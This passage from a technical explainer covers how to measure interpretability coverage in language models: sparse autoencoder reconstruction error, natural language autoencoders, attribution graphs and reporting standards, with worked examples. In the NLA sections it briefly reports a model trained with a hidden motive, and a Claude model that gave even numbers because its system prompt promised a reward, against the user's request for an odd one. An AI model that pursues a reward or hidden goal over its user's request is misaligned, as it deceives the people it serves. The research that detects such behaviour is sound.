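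Some studies report error rates by a unit's true status instead of its score, and these need a different formula. Kim and colleagues found that a rule using only scores passed 84% of the well-explained latents in their reference set but also 58% of the noisy ones. If those rates applied to a set of units of which 70% pass, and t is the share that are truly explained, then:

0.70 = 0.84 × t + 0.58 × (1 − t)

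This gives t = 46%, so the share unexplained would be 54% instead of 30%. The result is sensitive to errors in the two rates because they are so close. If the rule passed 50% of noisy latents instead of 58%, the share unexplained would be 41%. The reference set also contains unusually many ambiguous latents, so its error rates are probably too high for a typical set. Checking a random sample of one's own units is much more reliable than using rates from another study.

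## Measuring what the scored units leave out

An SAE only approximates a layer's activations. Even perfect descriptions of every latent would account only for the part of the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The rest, the reconstruction error, belongs to no latent, so it has no description or explanation score.

### Variance explained

Suppose a layer's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 3 on French text and −3 on English text, and the second is 1 in questions and −1 in statements. An SAE has learned one latent for French and one for English, both with perfect descriptions, but nothing for questions.

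| Text | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| French question | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 |
| French statement | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 1 |
| English question | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | 1 |
| English statement | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | 1 |

The share of variance explained compares these errors with the errors from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

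In this formula, x is the true activation, x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ is the average, which is (0, 0) in this example. Each activation has a squared distance of 10 from the average, so the SAE explains 1 − 4/40, or 90%, of the variance. All of its latents have perfect descriptions, but the missing 10% holds everything the layer represents about questions, so someone studying how the model recognises a question would find nothing relevant in the dictionary.

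Real SAEs often leave out more. The 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left out up to 35% of the variance, and a 2026 SAE for Gemma 2 2B left out 15%. Some models and layers are harder to reconstruct than others, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure progress. Some papers report the unexplained share instead of the explained share, as Gao and colleagues do with their normalised error.

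### Loss recovered

Variance explained treats all directions alike, whether or not the model uses them. Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction takes the place of the true activations:

loss recovered = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer zeroed − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. The loss rises to 3.5 when researchers set one layer's output to zero, and to 3.1 when they replace that output with its reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 0.4 of the 0.5 increase, so the loss recovered is 80%.

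On this scale, Bricken and colleagues' set of 4,096 latents scores 79%, and their set of 131,072 scores 94.5%. The researchers thought the 79% measured something real because removing particular latents, such as the one for Arabic script, made the expected tokens less likely.

The two figures also allow a rough estimate of how long the tail of missing latents that they warned about could be. The dictionary grew by a factor of 32, or five doublings, while the missing share fell from 21% to 5.5%, so each doubling removed about a quarter of what was still missing. At that rate, getting the missing share down to 1% would take about 11 million latents, for a layer of 512 neurons. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, but the estimate suggests that covering most of the last 5.5% would take many more latents than covering the first 94.5% did.

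### Why a zeroed layer flatters the result

The score depends heavily on how much zeroing raises the loss. Bricken and colleagues zeroed one MLP, and the rest of the model could still pass information forward. Many later SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, and zeroing this running total removes almost all the information that later layers use. If the loss in the example rose to 11 instead of 3.5, the same reconstruction would recover 7.9/8, or nearly 99%, although the model would predict text no better than before.

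Gao and colleagues ran into this problem with an SAE of 16 million latents for GPT-4. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 had the same loss as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They preferred this measure to the percentage of loss recovered, which was 98.2% and seems close to perfect.

Both figures can be right because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10%, a reconstruction that raised the loss by 11% would cancel the benefit of one tenfold increase. That 11% rise could still be tiny compared with the rise from zeroing the residual stream.

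In early 2025, Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders and reported the increase in loss directly, rather than relative to a zeroed layer. All the dictionaries below reconstruct an MLP's output and allow 32 active latents per token.

| Model | Latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 0.49% | not tested | 0.43% |
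| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 1.50% | not tested | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

Increases that look this small can match the effect of removing most of the training data. When Paulo and Belrose put a skip transcoder of the same design and size into the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, the loss rose to that of a version of the model trained on 25% of the data. An SAE on the residual stream had an effect equivalent to training on about 10%.

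Such equivalents can exaggerate the damage when a model has almost stopped improving, because a tiny rise in loss then corresponds to a large share of training. Pythia-160M's loss on the test passages didn't fall steadily during training, so the 25% is approximate. The figure also covers only one layer, and Paulo and Belrose expected that replacing every MLP with text-based predictions would make the model unusable.

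### Dark matter

Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of SAEs of different sizes and got a much better fit when the curve levelled off above zero. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or even unstructured noise, that a sparse dictionary can hardly learn.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself. For SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a matrix B that predicts each token's error from its activation:

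x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They called the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others, so memorisation couldn't inflate the test results.

In the example with French and English, all the error is linear. It always equals the second number of the activation, so a matrix that keeps the second number and deletes the first predicts the error perfectly. A larger SAE could learn a latent for questions and remove this error. Features that an SAE hasn't learned yet should show up mostly as linear error.

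In real SAEs, the matrix predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, with lower shares in larger dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and a linear formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Small and large SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens.

In the middle layers, increasing the number of latents reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same, as long as the number of active latents per token stayed fixed. Suppose an SAE explains 75% of the variance and the remaining 25% is half linear and half nonlinear. If more latents can remove only the linear half, no SAE of this kind can explain more than 87.5%, however large. Engels and colleagues assumed that the pattern continues beyond the sizes they tested, which may not be true. In some other layers, the nonlinear error did fall slightly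 as the number of latents grew, and allowing more active latents per token also reduced it.

They then tested whether the two kinds of error differ, starting from an SAE whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear. They trained one new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance in that part unexplained, while the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. Latents learned from the linear part also scored about five points higher on automated interpretability. These modest differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features still to be learned, but the SAE trained on it did find some structure.

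The nonlinear error also affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the part's size. Researchers making claims about coverage therefore can't dismiss the nonlinear error as harmless noise.

Two attempts to shrink the nonlinear error had limited success. A slower search for the best combination of latents on each token reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but hardly changed the nonlinear error. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. Attribution graphs show such unexplained error as separate nodes without descriptions.

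Engels and colleagues also suggested giving SAEs a dense side channel, a path that bypasses the sparse latents. The linear path in a skip transcoder is similar, and on Pythia-160M it reduced the increase in loss from 1.23% to 0.73%. But nobody describes or scores what passes through it. A skip transcoder can therefore preserve more of the model's performance while its described latents carry less of the layer's output. Reporting the loss with only the linear path would show how much the latents add.

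### Replacing activations with predictions from text

None of these measures depends on the descriptions. The stricter test replaces the true activations with ones predicted from the descriptions. In 2023 it was estimated to cost at least $12,500 per 4,096-token text, because the naive version needs about 410 million predictions, one for each of 100,000 latents on each token.

For *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose made about 327 million predictions with a small open model. They reduced the work by rewriting only the last token of each of 10,000 passages:

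1. The scorer read a latent's description and the passage, and rated the latent's activation on the last token from 0 to 10. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the scorer gave each one.
2. They rescaled each latent's predictions to have the same distribution as its true activations. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, only the highest thousandth of its predictions stay above zero.
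3. They kept the 32 highest predictions on each token, passed them through the transcoder's decoder and put the result into the model.

Without the second step, false alarms left the model performing as if it had barely been trained, and replacing even 20% of the latents did serious damage. With the second step, replacing all the latents still did about as much damage as zeroing the layer's output, so the loss recovered was close to 0%. The loss matched that of a model trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Results were similar for an SAE on the residual stream.

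The second step also used information beyond the descriptions, namely the true frequency and strength of each latent's activations. It removed many false alarms but also many correct predictions. The average latent in this transcoder is active on about one token in 1,000, so 10,000 passages contain about ten of its activations, very few for setting a cutoff.

That makes the result less conclusive than it appears. A version that used the empirical distribution as the target did beat zeroing. Paulo and Belrose expected the ordinary version to do nearly as well with 100,000 passages, but they lacked the resources to check.

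The experiment also supports using explanation scores to rank latents. Replacing latents in order of detection score, highest first, did less damage than replacing them at random. Random replacement did more damage than switching the latents off. Higher-scoring descriptions also produced fewer false alarms and misses. Detection scores can therefore show which descriptions are better even when none is good enough to stand in for its latent.

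### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids predicting thousands of latents by describing the whole activation at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs from two copies of the language model under study:

- The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token. It then writes four or five short passages, using at most about 500 tokens.
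- The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. It consists of the model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map.

In training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. This goal doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

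Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those summaries. After the first stage, the NLAs explained about 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60% to 80% for three Claude models.

Text that imitated input summaries written by a model that never saw the activations was thus enough to reach around half of the final figure. A text can therefore allow a good reconstruction while mostly describing what the model has read and little of what it is doing with it. The later training made the texts more informative about properties such as a user's occupation, but some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

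The variance figures are also not directly comparable with those for SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scaled every activation vector to the same length, so the text didn't have to convey each vector's magnitude. But all the other information had to pass through words, while an SAE's reconstruction uses exact numbers that no description supplies. Their variance figures also don't show how well the model would predict text if it continued from the rebuilt activations.

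Each NLA covers a single layer, and the choice of layer can matter. In a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, the motive appeared in descriptions from an NLA near the middle of the model but not in those from NLAs two thirds of the way through. Describing every activation also takes a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the variance explained from 38% to 71% took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

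### Whether the text is faithful

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a private code, in which words stand for something other than their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

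Codes can arise in simpler settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on templated stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored that wording but still responded to true claims. Testing with a separate reconstructor is a useful check for larger NLAs too, because a code developed within one NLA shouldn't work with a reconstructor trained outside it.

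Dingeto also audited a published NLA for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5, replacing specific claims in its text with false ones, one at a time. The NLA's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 changes made them noticeably worse. The 2% is a lower bound, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the gist of the text. Its quality held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words.

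If false details lower the score so little, training for a high score does little to stop a verbalizer from producing them. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the descriptions from four published NLAs into separate claims and compare them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

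One of their examples shows how both can happen. The source text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it offered several invented names. A reader could use it to guess what kind of text comes next, but not to learn the name.

The test compares claims only with the text before the activation, so it can count a correct claim about something the model has inferred as unsupported. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Nothing in the prompt indicated this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The share of false descriptions of the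 model's state is therefore probably lower than 76% to 93%, though nobody has measured it.

Studies disagree on whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs was substantial but stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing defects both increased as the reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and different judges, so both results could be right.

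Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to help remove the noise. This rewards descriptions for ruling out possible activations, even when they don't improve the best single guess. The change lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while usefulness stayed about the same.

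An NLA that explains 75% of the variance hasn't truthfully described 75% of the activation. Multiplying the 75% by the share of claims that are true wouldn't correct the figure, because some claims contribute much more to the reconstruction than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and checking important conclusions with other methods.

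Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there is a more basic problem than wrong details. A successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text may not correctly describe what the activation does in the model.

In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the description had captured a belief that influenced the choice.

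Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice but not that it must be a belief. The added difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had mentioned a penalty. A representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers could produce the same result. This objection seems right about the word "belief", but it is less of a problem for the narrower claim that the activation contained information about the reward and that the model used it.

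## Measuring how much behaviour can be traced

A unit can have an accurate description and still play no part in a particular answer. To measure coverage of behaviour, researchers start from a token the model produced and work back to the units that led to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the attribution graph for this purpose and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

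### Building an attribution graph

A graph usually covers one output token on one prompt. The researchers build it in six steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with latents. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
2. Add error nodes. At each layer and token, an error node supplies whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so the corrected model gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
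3. Freeze the attention. Attention moves information between tokens, and its pattern determines which earlier tokens each token reads from. Holding this pattern and the model's normalisation at their original values makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear.
4. Calculate the edges. The edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation times the weight that connects them.
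5. Trace influence to the output. The researchers take the absolute size of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.
6. Prune. They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence, typically about a tenth of all nodes.

If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the fifth step adds up paths of every length:

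B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Each entry of B is the total influence of one node on another.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read but lowers its coverage. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, on a scale where 1 means that error nodes and pruned nodes contribute nothing. The default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and 0.58. Researchers then group related latents by hand and draw a simpler diagram. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as latents that only indicate a prompt is about maths.

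### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the corrected replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Researchers therefore change some latents' contributions in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" latents through "Texas" latents to the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

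Some successful tests are less informative than this one. Ameisen and colleagues edited the model in a way that almost guarantees the direct effect of one latent on the next, so the useful evidence comes from later effects and the final output. They often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changed too little. They suspect that the edits capture only part of each mechanism.

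A broader test made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

### Influence from error nodes

An invented graph for the Dallas prompt shows how to calculate the share of influence that comes from error nodes. It has four latents, one of which, X, has no description that works.

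| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 30% "Texas", 10% "say a capital", 50% X, 10% error |
| "Texas" | 80% "Dallas", 20% error |
| "Dallas" | 100% prompt tokens |
| "say a capital" | 100% prompt tokens |
| X | 60% prompt tokens, 40% error |

The path from the prompt through "Dallas" and "Texas" carries 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, of the influence on the output. The path through X carries 30% and the one through "say a capital" carries 10%. These add up to a replacement score of 0.64, and the other 36% of the influence starts in error nodes.

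Completeness is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. If every node gets 90% of its input from latents or prompt tokens, completeness is 0.9. But on paths with four steps, only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the influence avoids error nodes.

Published scores show the same gap. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs for the 18-layer model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts, so about 38% of the influence started in error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores for the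 smaller models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, at about 0.95 for completeness and about 0.8 for replacement.

A transcoder with worse reconstruction can still produce a better graph. Of the four transcoder designs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one that left the most variance unexplained (32%) had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its having more active latents per token (452, compared with 360 for their own design), which gives influence more paths through latents.

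Error nodes also hide how poorly the latents might do alone. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder and no error correction, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but errors can compound from layer to layer. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

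The 50% figure applies to prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes very easy tokens, on which agreement would probably be higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from the memory tasks it studies. Much of that difference may come from the prompts, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without a description of them.

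### What frozen attention hides

A graph can have a high replacement score and still leave out the main step. For example, Haiku was given a text that mentioned Aunt Sally and later broke off after another "Aunt". Haiku completed it with "Sally", and the graph traced this answer to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" the first time.

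The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent active on tokens after "(b)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where freezing the attention made their graphs essentially useless.

Average scores can leave these cases out. Zhuo and colleagues used only prompts whose correct next token didn't appear earlier in the text, which excludes simple copying like the "Sally" example.

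The graphs also omit inactive latents by default. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing what switched off the "can't answer" latents, which the default graph doesn't show.

### The "quarter of prompts" figure

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is hard to quantify precisely. They add that even the successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

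The figure is the share of prompts for which the researchers judged that they had gained satisfying insight. They don't give the number of prompts or a fixed standard for satisfying insight. They also chose the prompts, so the rate could be higher or lower in ordinary use. It doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of Haiku, of its latents or of the influence on its outputs. For example, if each successful graph explained a tenth of the influence on its output, the successes would account for 2.5% of the influence, averaged across all the prompts.

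Success rates for narrower questions can be quite different. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned rhyming words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right latents, or the model may not have planned ahead.

Estimating the success rate in typical use would require drawing prompts at random and defining success in advance. Even then, 25 successes in 100 prompts would be compatible with a true rate between about 16% and 34%.

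### Success rates in later studies

Later studies don't seem to have repeated this judgement on a random sample of prompts, but some report rates for related tasks. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to describe and group the latents in graphs for Gemma 2 2B. For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the language model found a group for the intermediate state or country. It missed the relevant latents for two of the other three prompts, and the pruned graph for the third contained none.

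The 97% applies to one well-studied kind of question and measures only whether the intermediate step appeared. Gemma answered some of the prompts wrongly, and finding a "Texas" group in those cases doesn't explain the error.

In a more open-ended search, Patel and colleagues also built graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, after filtering out those with very predictable next tokens. A language model picked ten graphs for people to read, and the readers found two interesting. In one, latents for rivers were active before the text had mentioned water, apparently because the model was about to name a river. Two in 1,000 isn't a success rate, because the search was for surprising graphs and nobody needed to judge whether the other 990 made sense.

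Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, examined failures on four benchmarks covering instructions, maths, coding and long agent tasks. For each one, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have steered the model back towards a correct answer. They found a clear pair in about 196 of 926 failures (21%), with rates ranging from 17% to 41% across the benchmarks.

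On three of the benchmarks, tracing influence revealed a likely cause for most of these clear cases. For instance, a small model used a comma despite being told not to, apparently because the word "commas" in the instruction had too little influence. Many of the maths errors remained unexplained. Even if the method explained every clear case, it would cover only 21% of the failures, though a less strict rule for choosing pairs would raise that share. Tan and colleagues traced influence through whole activation vectors rather than described units, so their results don't show how many failures unit descriptions could explain.

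Other researchers measure how much of a task a fixed set of units can perform. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses work by Marks and colleagues on how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, but the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted covered only about a fifth of it. Their faithfulness was 0.21, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with the latents held at their average values.

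In the same work, it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues later found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour on the same benchmark. The number of units needed evidently depends on how researchers find them, and perhaps on the model.

### Weighting scores by influence

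Influence can also serve as a weight for explanation scores, so that a latent counts for more if it contributes more to the output. Suppose the latents in the invented Dallas graph have the following scores, and a latent needs 0.5 to count as explained:

| Latent | Explanation score | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| "Dallas" | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| "say a capital" | 0.7 | 0.10 |
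| X | 0.1 | 0.50 |

With s for a latent's score and w for its influence:

influence-weighted mean = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The plain mean is 0.63 and the weighted mean is 0.51. Three of the four latents (75%) pass, but they account for only 56% of the total influence (0.64 out of 1.14).

The 56% is still too high because it leaves out the error nodes and counts the path through "Dallas" and "Texas" twice, once for each latent. A stricter calculation treats X as another error node and recalculates the replacement score, as Ameisen and colleagues do with pruned nodes. Only the paths through "Texas" (24%) and "say a capital" (10%) remain, so explained latents carry 34% of the influence from the prompt to the output.

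Weights from one graph apply only to one prompt. To measure coverage over many prompts, researchers can repeat the calculation for each prompt in a random sample and average the results.

The weights are fairly good estimates. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured the effect on later latents. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. A latent's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation did. These experiments kept the attention patterns fixed, so they didn't test whether the weights miss effects that work by changing attention.

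A good score for a neuron's description may not apply to the activation that matters in a particular graph. Choi and colleagues noted that influential neurons often act outside the activation range their descriptions were based on. They also found neurons described as being about the Bible that were active on unrelated text.

Suppose the "Texas" latent in the invented graph is only weakly active and its description doesn't fit weak activations. The latent then no longer counts as explained, and coverage falls from 34% to 10%. Researchers should therefore test each influential unit's description on passages where the unit is about as active as it was in the graph.

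A description can also be wrong about a latent's role in a calculation. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one latent as representing sums that end in 5, but it responded to an earlier step, adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed such mistakes because they could check every two-digit addition problem. Most subjects can't be checked this exhaustively. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grouping units by both what affects them and what they affect, then having a language model describe each group's role.

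### Explanation scores and steering

If high-scoring latents were the most useful for changing a model's behaviour, coverage by score would also indicate how much of that behaviour people could control. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests a version of this idea on 90 SAEs for three language models. It measures interpretability with SAEBench's automated score, and usefulness by steering, which is how well amplifying latents pushes the model's writing towards a concept.

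A language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. A latent therefore can't score well just by making the steered model repeat one word.

More interpretable SAEs tended to steer somewhat better. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better, compared with 50% if the two scores were unrelated.

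The relation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. It was 0.18 for those with 160 or 320, and slightly negative for those with 520 or more. With only 15 SAEs at each level, the negative values could easily be due to chance.

The study then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This raised steering scores by about 53% compared with the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. But the paper's overview describes this correlation as being between interpretability and the improvement from selection. If so, more interpretable SAEs didn't gain more from selection, but they might still steer better overall.

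Both comparisons use averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the best-described latents within an SAE are the best ones to steer with. Anyone choosing latents to control a model should therefore test their effects directly.

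## Reporting coverage

Readers can judge a coverage figure only if they know what the researchers counted, what they left out and how they tested the rest. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that papers often show carefully selected examples and may leave out failures and coverage statistics.

In a hypothetical example of fuller reporting, a team trains an SAE with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of a language model. Of these, 1,638 (10%) activate too rarely to score. The team scores a random sample of 400 from the other 14,746, and 248 pass.

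share of scorable latents = 248 / 400 = 62%

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400) ≈ 2.4 points

The true share of scorable latents that are explained is therefore probably within about 5 points of 62%. Coverage of the whole dictionary is 56% (0.62 × 14,746 / 16,384) if the rare latents count as unexplained, and 66% if they all count as explained. Both 62% and 56% are correct, but readers need to know which total each refers to.

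### Two published proposals

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five fields:

- the text collection, with its size and subject matter
- the number of activating examples and the method of choosing them
- the number of independent samples of passages
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

In the proposed Stability Check, researchers repeat the scoring while changing one factor, by default the sample of passages. Scores pass if their intraclass correlation is at least 0.5. Rankings pass if the lists of top latents from different runs overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Overlap is measured by the Jaccard index, the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

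The second threshold is very lenient for short lists. If the team compares the top ten of its 400 latents from two runs, the expected index by chance is about 0.013. Lists that share just one latent have an index of 1/19, or about 0.053, which is four times chance, so they pass easily. For circuits, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tentatively suggests a minimum average index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples of the data. Two lists of ten would need to share about nine latents to reach that.

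The checklist has no field for excluded latents, the distribution of scores, the bar, the reconstruction error or the scorer, which the study kept fixed. The invented team could fill in every field and publish 62% without mentioning the 1,638 rare latents. But Van der Ben and colleagues designed the checklist for comparing SAEs across papers, not for measuring coverage. They also call passing the Stability Check a minimum condition that doesn't guarantee the scores are valid.

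A stable score can still come from a shortcut, because a flaw present in every run adds no variation. Chen therefore proposes printing each score beside that of the best rule that doesn't use the explanations, tested on the same items. The Neuronpedia fuzzing results for GPT-2 small would then read "0.838 (best rule 0.979)". The best rule here accepts a passage only if its middle token is marked, and it does slightly better than the counting rule. Readers would see at once that the level of the score is not evidence about the descriptions. Chen's standard also includes a control with shuffled descriptions.

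This comparison is only as good as its list of rules. Chen asks researchers to fix the list in advance because picking the best rule afterwards exaggerates what such rules can do, but a fixed list may miss a shortcut. The rules also ignore the words in the passages, so they can't reveal, for example, a scorer that accepts any unusual-looking passage. Chen's proposal also doesn't cover exclusions, the share of units that pass, or the reconstruction error.

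### A form for coverage reports

The form below combines the two proposals and adds what they leave out. All the entries in the last column are invented.

| Line | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Units and exclusions | model, layer, number of units, number excluded and why | middle layer; 16,384 latents; 1,638 too rare to score, including 200 that never activated |
| Test text | collection, amount, passage length, special tokens | 50 million tokens of web text; 256-token passages, each with a start marker |
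| Explainer and scorer | names, versions, examples shown, type of test | both named; 40 examples; detection on 100 active and 100 inactive passages |
| Distribution | full cumulative curve, with quantiles | 5th percentile 0.52, lower quartile 0.67, median 0.80, upper quartile 0.89, 95th percentile 0.96 |
| Bar and baselines | the bar, when it was set, and what useless descriptions score | 0.75, set in advance; 8 of 400 shuffled descriptions pass; best explanation-free rule 0.51; no random-model control |
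| Coverage | share of scorable units and of all units | 62%, give or take 5 points; 56% of all latents if the rare ones count as unexplained |
| Repeat runs | ICC and changed verdicts on fresh passages | ICC 0.90; 56 of 400 verdicts change |
| Checked tails | random samples from both sides of the bar | 5 of 50 low scorers had a good description; 4 of 50 high scorers had a bad one |
| Activity | share of activation on units that pass | 53% |
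| Reconstruction error | missing variance and rise in loss | 20% of variance; loss rises from 3.00 to 3.15 |
| Behaviour | success rate on randomly drawn prompts | 11 of 50 traced |

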